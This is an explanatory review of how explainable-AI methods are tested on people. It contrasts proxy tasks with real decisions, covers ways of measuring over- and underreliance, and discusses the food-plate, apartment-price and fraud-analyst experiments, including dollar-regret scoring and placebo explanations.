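# Proxy tasks, missing stakes and incentives in user studies of explainable AI

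## How explanations are tested on people, and three ways a test can differ from real use

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to help people judge the output of machine learning models by giving reasons for it. Such a model learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a chest scan, into an output, such as "nodule" or "no nodule". A user who sees only the output has little to go on when deciding whether to believe it. An explanation comes with the output and should tell the user why the model gave it. Researchers run experiments with human participants to find out whether people decide better with an explanation than without one.

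A radiologist might read chest scans with the help of an AI system that gives AI advice, meaning a recommended answer that the radiologist may accept or reject. The system can explain its advice by marking the region of the scan that counted most towards the answer, or by showing similar earlier scans with their confirmed diagnoses. If the input includes facts about the patient, the system can also list how far age or smoking pushed the answer one way or the other. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and found all of these explanations in use, along with if-then rules, written rationales and counterfactuals, which describe how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

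The most common kind of explanation, described in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), gives each input feature an importance score. A global method computes one set of scores for the whole model, while a local method computes new scores for each case, such as a patient. The paper takes an example from the inventors of LIME, a widely used local method, in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list is meant to help a doctor judge whether to trust the prediction.

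That hope can fail even when the scores describe the model correctly. Suppose a model must predict y from x₂, a disturbance unrelated to y, and an instrument reading x₁ = y − x₂. The best model adds the two inputs to recover y, so it gives the unrelated x₂ as much weight as x₁. Age can play the same role in medicine. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor or that the model is faulty. Haufe and colleagues therefore call for formal criteria for a correct explanation. Such criteria would still not show how readers use the explanation, which has to be tested with people.

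Few papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large publication database and identified 128, or 0.7%, that did so. They searched only titles and abstracts for words about human testing, so they probably missed some. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many did little more than ask participants whether the method was explainable.

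### What a user study looks like

The more careful studies follow a similar pattern. Researchers recruit participants, mostly crowd workers who do small paid jobs through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. The 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had about 309 participants on average. Participants read instructions, may practise, and then work through a series of cases, such as 20 chest scans, with AI advice on each. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because if the AI were always right, researchers could not tell good judgment from blind agreement.

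Seven of the 22 studies had no working model, and the researchers simulated the advice. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets them choose how often the AI errs and on which cases, though Lai and colleagues warn that realistic errors are hard to invent. When the model is real, it usually picks one label out of a few. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions only a few studies of reliance on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in which participants judged whether factual statements were true.

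Researchers assign participants to conditions at random. One group might read the scans unaided, another with AI advice, and another with advice and an explanation. Comparing the two groups that get advice gives the effect of the explanation, while comparing the explanation group with the unaided group also includes the effect of the advice. In 20 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could revise. This order lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but it may also change how people behave. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

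User studies usually measure accuracy, reliance and trust. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. Reliance is how far people follow the advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure with a questionnaire. People's attitudes can differ from their results. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports an experiment modelled on matching submitted papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, yet made worse decisions.

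### Counting overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose a reader sees 20 scans, some with a nodule and some without, and the AI gets 5 of them wrong. The reader agrees with the AI on 14 of the 15 scans where it is right and on 3 of the 5 where it is wrong. Overreliance is then 3 out of 5, or 60%, and underreliance is 1 out of 15, or about 7%. The reader's accuracy is 16 out of 20. A reader who accepted all of the AI's advice would have no underreliance, 100% overreliance and the AI's accuracy of 15 out of 20.

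Ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used the simple count above, and ten used a stricter one that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The stricter count also takes the reader's first answer into account, since the AI did not cause a miss if the reader would have missed the nodule without help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a version in which overreliance occurs only when the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. It replaces underreliance with cases where the person keeps a wrong first answer despite right advice. The table sorts the same 20 decisions both ways.

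| AI advice | First answer | Final answer | Scans | Simple count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 11 | appropriate | left out |
| right | wrong | right | 3 | appropriate | correct reliance on the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | 1 | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 2 | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 1 | overreliance | overreliance |
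| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | overreliance | left out |

The stricter count includes only the three of the five badly advised scans that the reader first got right, so overreliance falls from 60% to 1 out of 3. Underreliance rises from 7% to 1 out of 4. Two papers could thus report very different numbers for the same behaviour. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing only people's accuracy with and without the AI. Here the reader had 14 scans right at first and 16 after the advice, but that gain of two doesn't show that the reader gave up a correct answer on one scan because of the advice.

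### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted tests of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use, and later researchers adopted the scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task with the people who normally do it. For example, radiologists diagnose scans with and without explanations, and researchers check whether the explanations improve the diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include in this category experiments in which experts do a shortened or partial version of their work.

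Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. A common example is forward simulation, in which a participant sees a scan and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. It uses a formal property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. For example, a researcher might assume that shorter explanations are easier to follow and show that a new method produces shorter ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this approach mainly for types of model that experiments with people have already validated.

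Chen and Talwalkar order the levels from cheap and uninformative to expensive and specific, and add a step. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can train a program on exactly what a participant would see and check whether it can produce the right answer. If it cannot, the explanation probably does not contain enough information to help. Even if it can, people may ignore or misread the information, so this step only narrows down what to test.

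The simpler levels of evaluation are useful only if their results carry over to the most realistic one. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed it as an open problem to determine which features of a real task a simplified one has to keep. Their definitions also leave out the consequences of a wrong answer. For example, a radiologist who reads archived scans in a laboratory is the right person doing the right task, but a mistake there harms no patient.

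### The question, the stakes and the people

The differences are easier to see one at a time, starting with a hospital radiologist who sees AI advice on a patient's scan, decides whether there is a nodule and signs the report.

Suppose first that only the question changes, and the radiologist has to predict the AI's answer (forward simulation). This is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the decision of interest. Deciding about the nodule, with the freedom to use or ignore the AI, is an actual decision task. Buçinca and colleagues point out that forward simulation forces people to attend to the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it. The scoring also differs, because correctly predicting the AI's output on the five scans it gets wrong means giving a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist could score 20 out of 20 at forward simulation without having the skill the hospital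 needs, which is picking out the five bad answers.

A test with the same question and the same radiologist can still differ from real use in its stakes, meaning what the radiologist or anyone else gains or loses by the outcome. If the scan comes from an archive and the radiologist receives flat pay, a fixed sum whatever the answers, a mistake has no consequences and the answer is a hypothetical judgment. The researchers can add a performance bonus, say a dollar for each correct scan. Flat pay and bonuses are both incentive schemes, rules that link a participant's behaviour to payment. With a bonus, the radiologist has something to lose, but the loss is small and affects nobody else. In the hospital, a missed nodule may leave a patient's cancer untreated for months, and the radiologist has to answer for it to the patient and to colleagues, possibly in court. A larger bonus raises the participant's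 own stake, but it doesn't put a patient at risk or make the participant responsible for one.

Participants can also have little at stake in a study on a serious subject. Lai and colleagues found that most studies chose topics where real decisions matter a great deal, such as medicine or criminal justice, but seldom recruited experts as participants. A crowd worker who guesses whether a defendant will reoffend faces no more risk than one who guesses how popular a song will be.

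Some evidence on the effect of real consequences comes from a radiology study that did not concern explanations. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists re-read, in a laboratory, mammograms they had originally read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = .035), and they also differed less from one another there. The people and the images were the same, so neither can account for the gap. Responsibility for patients may not account for all of it either, because the laboratory set was enriched with more abnormal cases than a clinic normally sees, and that alone can shift how readily a reader calls something suspicious.

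Last, a test can keep the same scan, question and pay but replace the radiologist with a crowd worker. A radiologist can look at the marked region and see that it is only a blood vessel. Most crowd workers cannot, so they can only take the mark as a reason to believe the AI or ignore it. A medical student falls somewhere in between. Lai and colleagues expect people to rely on the AI more when a task is hard for them, which would raise overreliance among lay participants whatever the explanation looked like. Yet 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants.

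Recruiting professionals does not by itself make it clear whether explanations help. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI advice. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Clinicians, like crowd workers, can face different decisions and different consequences for being wrong, and a tally of results cannot separate the effects of these differences.

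A typical online study differs from use in a hospital because the participants are lay people, mistakes harm nobody, and sometimes the question is a proxy. If explanations fail to help in such a study, or help a great deal, the cause could be any of these differences or the explanation itself. Identifying the cause requires a comparison that changes as little as possible. Buçinca and colleagues made such a comparison by varying the question asked, using pictures of food plates instead of scans.

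## Guessing the AI's answer versus deciding for oneself: the food-plate experiment

Buçinca and colleagues chose food for their experiments because crowd workers know something about it and might want an AI's help with it. Each participant looked at photographs of 24 plates. The question about each plate was whether fat made up at least a given percentage of its nutrients. The simulated AI answered correctly on 18 plates and wrongly on 6. Its errors came at the same points in the sequence for everyone, three in each half, but on different foods for different people.

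The AI came with one of two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations, which the researchers call inductive, showed four other plates that the AI had supposedly classed as similar, and participants had to work out what those plates had in common. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised, so that participants could reason about the plate from their general knowledge of those foods. Either kind could reveal a mistake. One list named avocados and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets. On another plate, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which participants could discover by comparing the photograph with the four examples. Everyone who saw explanations saw examples for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12, and the order varied.

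### One set of plates, two questions

The proxy task was forward simulation. Participants saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and answered "What will the AI decide?" The researchers recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and dropped 17 because of their answers to common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is. The other 183 earned $2 each for about seven minutes' work.

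In the actual decision task, participants in a separate experiment judged the fat content themselves, whereas people in the proxy task knew the correct answer and had to work out the AI's. Of 113 recruits, 102 passed the same kind of check. Eighteen of them worked without an AI, 19 saw the AI's advice alone, and 65 saw the advice with explanations. They earned $5 each for about ten minutes.

The explanation that people favoured changed with the task:

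| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredient lists | Actual task: examples | Actual task: ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers where the AI erred | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The trust gaps are small on a five-point scale, but each was statistically significant in its own experiment, and they point in opposite directions. They differ by 0.39 points, which by a rough calculation from the reported test statistics is a little over three times the standard error of that difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

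In the last row, a correct answer in the proxy task means correctly guessing that the AI would get the plate wrong, while in the actual task it means judging the food correctly despite wrong advice. Because the question had only two answers, subtracting the actual-task figures from 100% gives the rate of overreliance. People accepted wrong advice 37% of the time with examples and 52% with ingredient lists.

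Overall accuracy in the actual task did not show this difference. People without an AI got 0.46 of the plates right, no better than chance. Advice alone raised this to 0.68, and advice with explanations to 0.74, almost exactly the AI's own 0.75. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly overall. In each half, the AI was right on nine plates and wrong on three. When it was right, people scored 0.78 with examples and 0.81 with ingredient lists. When it was wrong, they scored 0.63 and 0.48. The totals were therefore nearly equal, at about 8.9 correct plates out of 12 with examples and 8.7 with lists.

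### Why the task might change the verdict

Buçinca and colleagues argue that the results reversed because forward simulation forces people to pay attention to the explanations, and people then favour the kind that takes less effort. Participants in the proxy task did rate the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). In the actual task, participants didn't have to read the explanations. The researchers suspect that people found the lists too tiring to check, relied on the AI instead, and perhaps took the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent system. That would account for both the higher trust and the missed errors.

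The account is plausible, since people tend to avoid mental effort, but the experiments did not test it. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the proxy task, and they report no measure of attention, such as reading time, in either task. They offer the account cautiously, writing "we suspect".

Several other differences between the two experiments could have caused or contributed to the reversal. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two tasks, so the samples may have differed to begin with. Pay also differed, at roughly $17 an hour in the proxy task and $30 in the actual one. It is unknown whether higher pay made people more careful, but if it did, people in the actual task should have read more attentively, contrary to the attention account. Participants in the proxy task could also see the true fat content and check an explanation against it before rating their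 trust in the AI, while those in the actual task had to rate it without that check.

Showing the true fat content also weakens the proxy task because participants could predict many of the AI's answers without using the explanations. A participant who read off the fat content and always assumed that the AI would be right would have scored 18 out of 24, or 0.75. The average participant scored 0.64 with either kind of explanation. The proxy experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped participants predict the AI's answers.

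Flat pay may also explain the preference for examples. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), which compared several kinds of question about a model's explanations, warns that Mechanical Turk workers may be more satisfied with tasks they finish faster, because speed raises their hourly pay. An easier explanation would then get higher ratings in a proxy task even if it wasn't a better explanation.

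Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and found the same pattern of statistical significance in the main results. They give no figures for the repeat. It makes a chance result less likely, but it has the same differences in samples, pay and information.

How far the proxy task misled is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. Its ratings wrongly predicted which explanation people would trust when deciding for themselves. But a designer who followed those ratings would have chosen the examples, which were better for catching the AI's mistakes, while one who followed the ratings from the actual task would have chosen the ingredient lists, which led to more overreliance. This may be luck, since it rests on two explanations and one topic, but the harm in this case would have come from trusting the ratings, whichever task they came from.

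Buçinca and colleagues count their second experiment, which used the "actual" task, as application-grounded evaluation because they consider the general public the intended users of a nutrition aid and therefore the right group to test. But the participants' decisions had no real consequences. Participants did not eat the food, and Buçinca and colleagues report no performance bonus in either experiment.

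### Thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues brought 11 people, mostly graduate students, into a laboratory to find out why people preferred one kind of explanation. The participants did the actual decision task while saying their thoughts aloud. One who favoured the examples took the similar pictures as proof that the AI had data behind it. Another trusted the lists, reasoning that an AI that correctly recognised steak probably knew more about its fat than a person would.

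The researchers expected these 11 to resemble the online participants who had done the same task, but their responses were closer to those of the proxy group. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that talking about the explanations, a method researchers use to observe behaviour, made people attend to them, much as the proxy task had done.

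Eleven people is a small sample, however. If a group had no preference at all, a split at least as lopsided as eight to three would appear in nearly a quarter of samples of that size. The participants were also younger, mostly postgraduates, and working in a laboratory, so they differed from the online workers in more than speaking aloud. The attention account doesn't fit well with their agreeing with wrong advice more often when it came with examples. Many of them said that examples made errors easier to spot, and the online participants had caught more errors with examples.

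Evidence on thinking aloud in general suggests a smaller disturbance. The review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud did not change performance by itself, but instructions to explain one's thoughts improved it. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles and compared them with 60 who worked in silence. Those who thought aloud took longer, 125 seconds per problem against 118, and solved 49% of the problems against 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that talking had changed how people reasoned.

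People can't solve an arithmetic puzzle without thinking, and Wurgaft and colleagues paid ten cents for each one solved. People with AI advice can skip the thinking, so speaking aloud might affect them more. Another think-aloud study of explanations, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), acknowledges that silent participants may engage less with explanations, especially when little is at stake. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this directly, which would require giving all participants the same advice and randomly assigning them to speak or stay silent.

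### Trust ratings and performance

People trusted the ingredient lists more and caught fewer errors with them. Differences in pay or recruitment between the two experiments cannot explain this finding, because it comes from 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation in the actual task. A follow-up by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, supports it. In the follow-up, 199 crowd workers replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates on a plate, with advice from a simulated AI that was again right 75% of the time. Participants who trusted the AI more or liked using it more did worse on plates where it was wrong. This time there was a small stake, a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch of recruits.

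Later studies with other materials mostly agree that ratings are a poor guide. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of highlighting the parts of an image that counted most towards a classifier's answer. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, trusted the three equally and were equally satisfied with them, but one, Grad-CAM, left them better at predicting how the classifier would perform. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores, and people were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites a similar result for a prototype nutrition app, where placebic explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

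Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations accompanying a large language model's answers improved people's ratings of the responses and made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Participants who saw an explanation were right 78.2% of the time when the model was correct and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. None of these participants had professional responsibility for the answers, and explanations may affect professionals' confidence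 in their own decisions differently.

### Other comparisons of predicting and deciding

Before the food-plate experiment, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) compared the two tasks more cleanly by having the same people do both. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. For each apartment, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. Some could see the formula and others could not, and the formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, and each of the 1,250 participants received a flat $2.50.

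People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at forward simulation. But in their own estimates, they followed the model no more closely than people who had eight features and no formula, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. The model priced an artificial apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

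These experiments avoid most of the weaknesses of the food-plate comparison, because the people, the pay and the apartments were the same in both tasks. They also complicate the attention account. Everyone had to work out the model's answer just before deciding, so nobody could have skipped the formula entirely, yet it did not help them spot a bad price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that its details distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When a further experiment added a line of text pointing out the unusual apartments, seeing the formula made essentially no difference. People can apparently know how a model reaches its answers and still not notice when a case falls outside what it handles well.

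No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run both tasks on the same explanations. Researchers still use forward simulation, but they disagree about what it is for. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses success at predicting a model to measure how useful its explanations are. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) calls forward simulation a "decision task", although participants only predict what the AI will say. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that most evaluations rely on proxies that rarely reflect how useful an explanation is to the people who receive it. Some evaluators now replace the human participant with a language model, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can predict the answer without using the explanation. The food-plate participants could take a similar shortcut, because their screens showed the true fat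 content.

The more careful defence is that forward simulation tests a precondition. *CoAX* (2026) treats understanding an AI's predictions as necessary for working well with it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, accept that results from proxy tasks may not carry over to decisions, but argue that an explanation that cannot help people predict the AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions.

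Their own experiment shows that people can predict an AI's answers without knowing what the AI bases them on. Two hundred participants learned to predict whether a simulated AI would label a curve A or B, using a heatmap that marked the part of the curve behind the label. When the heatmap was fully correct, they predicted 69% of the labels, where guessing would give 50%. When only 70% of the marked area was correct, they predicted 54%. Some people who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI was using. Of the 51 who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 14 named the right pattern. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their prediction scores only in that group, so the ratings were least informative where the explanations were faulty.

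Forward simulation may still save researchers time by filtering out useless explanations, but the food-plate experiment shows its limits as a way to choose between explanations that pass. Examples and ingredient lists tied at 0.64 when people predicted the AI's answers, but when people decided for themselves, they caught its mistakes 63% of the time with one and 48% with the other.

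## Fraud analysts tested twice, with opposite conclusions

Unlike the studies of food plates and apartment prices, two experiments on online fraud tested professionals on the kind of decision they make at work. The experiments shared a retailer, a model and the same three analysts, yet they led to opposite advice on whether to show explanations alongside the model's score. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that analysts became less accurate when they saw the score, and that explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and found that the score helped, while the explanations mainly slowed the analysts down.

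### The analysts' job

Both teams included researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and both worked with the same large online retailer. The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees to give each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617. Human analysts review the orders in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules flag, so they mostly see cases where the model is least certain. For each order, they can see the items, the billing and shipping addresses, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history.

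Each explanation in these experiments listed the six features that moved the score most, in green if they lowered the risk and in red if they raised it. Three methods supplied the lists. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an order, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's weights are the importance scores. SHAP takes the difference between the model's average output and its output for this order and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is the average change it makes when added to every possible combination of the others. TreeInterpreter also splits the output into a starting value and one contribution per feature, according to its page on PyPI, a public software library. It follows the order down each tree and credits each feature with the change at the branch where it appears. This can mislead, as Lundberg, Erion and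 Lee (2018) showed with two toy models of illness. The TreeInterpreter approach gives a cough less credit in the model where the cough counts for more.

The three lists often differed. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in nearly 90% of its lists. The analysts gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide faster.

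### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues ran three stages. The analysts first saw only the data on each order, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation. They could approve or decline each order. The researchers chose the sample so that about half of the orders were fraudulent.

| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Average time |
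|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts about 15 seconds faster and 11 percentage points less accurate, which left them no better than a coin toss. The three explanation methods recovered between 5.5 and 8.7 of those points. The drop in accuracy just met the study's lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.10 (p = 0.08), but the recovery did not. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the recovery as a statistically significant gain, but Jesus and colleagues state that no explanation method differed significantly from the score alone. By a rough calculation, even the gain from SHAP,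 the best of the three, is a little under two standard errors, and testing three methods made a lucky result more likely.

The mix of orders may also explain some of the drop and recovery. The rates in the table imply that about 46% of orders were fraudulent in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage. The analysts missed most frauds, so the second mix was harder for them. With equal shares of frauds in every stage, the drop would be about 7 points instead of 11, and the explanations would recover roughly 4 to 7 points.

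### What the second team changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues used the same model, explanation methods and analysts as the first study, but changed most of the rest of the experiment. The analysts saw only orders that were new to them.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds | 50%, by resampling | 15%, as in the retailer's review queue |
| Analysts' options | approve or decline | approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
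| Main measure | accuracy | percent dollar regret |
| Extra comparisons | none | random and irrelevant explanations |
| Orders per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | about the explanations only | about confidence and information, in every arm |
| Interviews | none | all three analysts |

Each arm used a different version of the screen, such as one showing the data, the score and a LIME explanation. Each analyst worked in every arm, and the researchers randomly assigned orders to arms.

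The share of frauds, or base rate, affects accuracy even if the analysts' behavior stays the same. Resampling to 50% is a sensible way to get more frauds out of a small sample, but it gives the analysts' weakness at catching fraud far more weight than it has in the retailer's queue. If the analysts in the first experiment had caught frauds and wrongly declined orders at the same rates under the real base rate of 15%, their accuracy would have been 77% with data only, 72% with the score and between 78% and 80% with explanations. All three explanation methods would then have beaten the data-only stage, which they trailed in the published results.

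At 15%, however, accuracy becomes a poor measure. An analyst who approved every order without looking would score 85%.

The base rate can also change how people behave. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. In a later field experiment on a medical labelling platform, the researchers kept the share of cancerous cells at 20%, except among the images that came with feedback, where they varied it. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous.

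People thus seem to have an expectation about how common the target is, and feedback shapes it. Fraud analysts bring one from their daily work. In every stage of the first experiment, they approved about three-quarters or more of the orders, although about half were fraudulent. In a 2022 preprint of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the fraud rate the analysts expected and the rate in the sample could have hurt their performance.

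How often the algorithm raises an alarm has a similar effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports a simulation of judges who receive a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that the algorithm recommended detention more often, its measured effect on the judges' decisions shrank.

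### Dollars in place of accuracy

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but a retailer cares about the size of the order and the kind of mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore scored the analysts by percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

They estimated that a good order is worth four times its price if it goes through: the sale itself, plus three times as much in later purchases by the same customer. If an analyst declines it, half of customers will pay another way and nine in ten will stay with the retailer. The expected loss is then 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. An approved fraud costs the retailer the goods and a surcharge, and may attract more fraudsters and penalties from card companies. The researchers set this loss at three times the price. Declining a fraud neither earns nor loses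 anything. The formula is:

regret = (0.8 × value of good orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all good orders)

Suppose an analyst reviews a good order for $1,000 and a fraudulent one for $50. Perfect decisions would earn $4,000. Declining both orders would lose $800, a regret of 20%, while approving both would lose $150, a regret of 3.75%. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, because the analyst is right about one order out of two.

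If the good order is for $50 and the fraud for $1,000, perfect decisions earn $200. Declining both still gives a regret of 20%, but approving both now loses $3,000, a regret of 1,500%. Accuracy is again 50% in both cases. Regret can exceed 100% because frauds add to the losses but not to the possible earnings. A few large orders can therefore dominate the result, which makes regret noisier than accuracy.

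Regret penalizes approving every order. If fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average price, that strategy would produce a regret of about 13%, worse than the analysts achieved in any arm.

The researchers chose the weights partly by judgment. They based the weight for later purchases on the retailer's customers, who came back 2.3 times a year on average. They could not tell from the data how many declined customers pay another way, so they assumed half. They then tried a range of values for every weight, including a cost of one to six times the price for a missed fraud. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between arms.

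In other settings, the better decision-maker can depend on how each type of error is weighted. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges with a pretrial risk score at predicting whether defendants would fail to appear in court. The judges were preferable when a false alarm counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed case.

### Placebo explanations

The random and irrelevant explanations served as placebos. The random ones listed real features of the model, chosen by chance. The irrelevant ones listed true facts that have nothing to do with fraud, such as the number of cents in the price or the presence of "ave" in the address. In both cases the researchers assigned the red and green at random.

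*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) recounts an experiment that motivates such a control. People were more willing to grant a request when it came with a justification, even one that conveyed no information. An AI's explanation might work the same way. If a real explanation raised accuracy by five points and a placebo raised it by four, only one point of the gain would come from the content.

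The survey found that most user studies compared explanations with no explanation. This design cannot separate the two effects, and *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* calls it flawed. A checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends both kinds of control, one without explanations and one with, for example, random explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that very few studies have used placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues had both controls, since one of their arms showed only the score.

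### The second set of results

| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
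| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds (p = 0.0001) and raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03). Accuracy rose because the analysts declined fewer good orders, but they caught no more frauds than before. Dollar regret barely changed, because declining a good order costs less than approving a fraudulent one.

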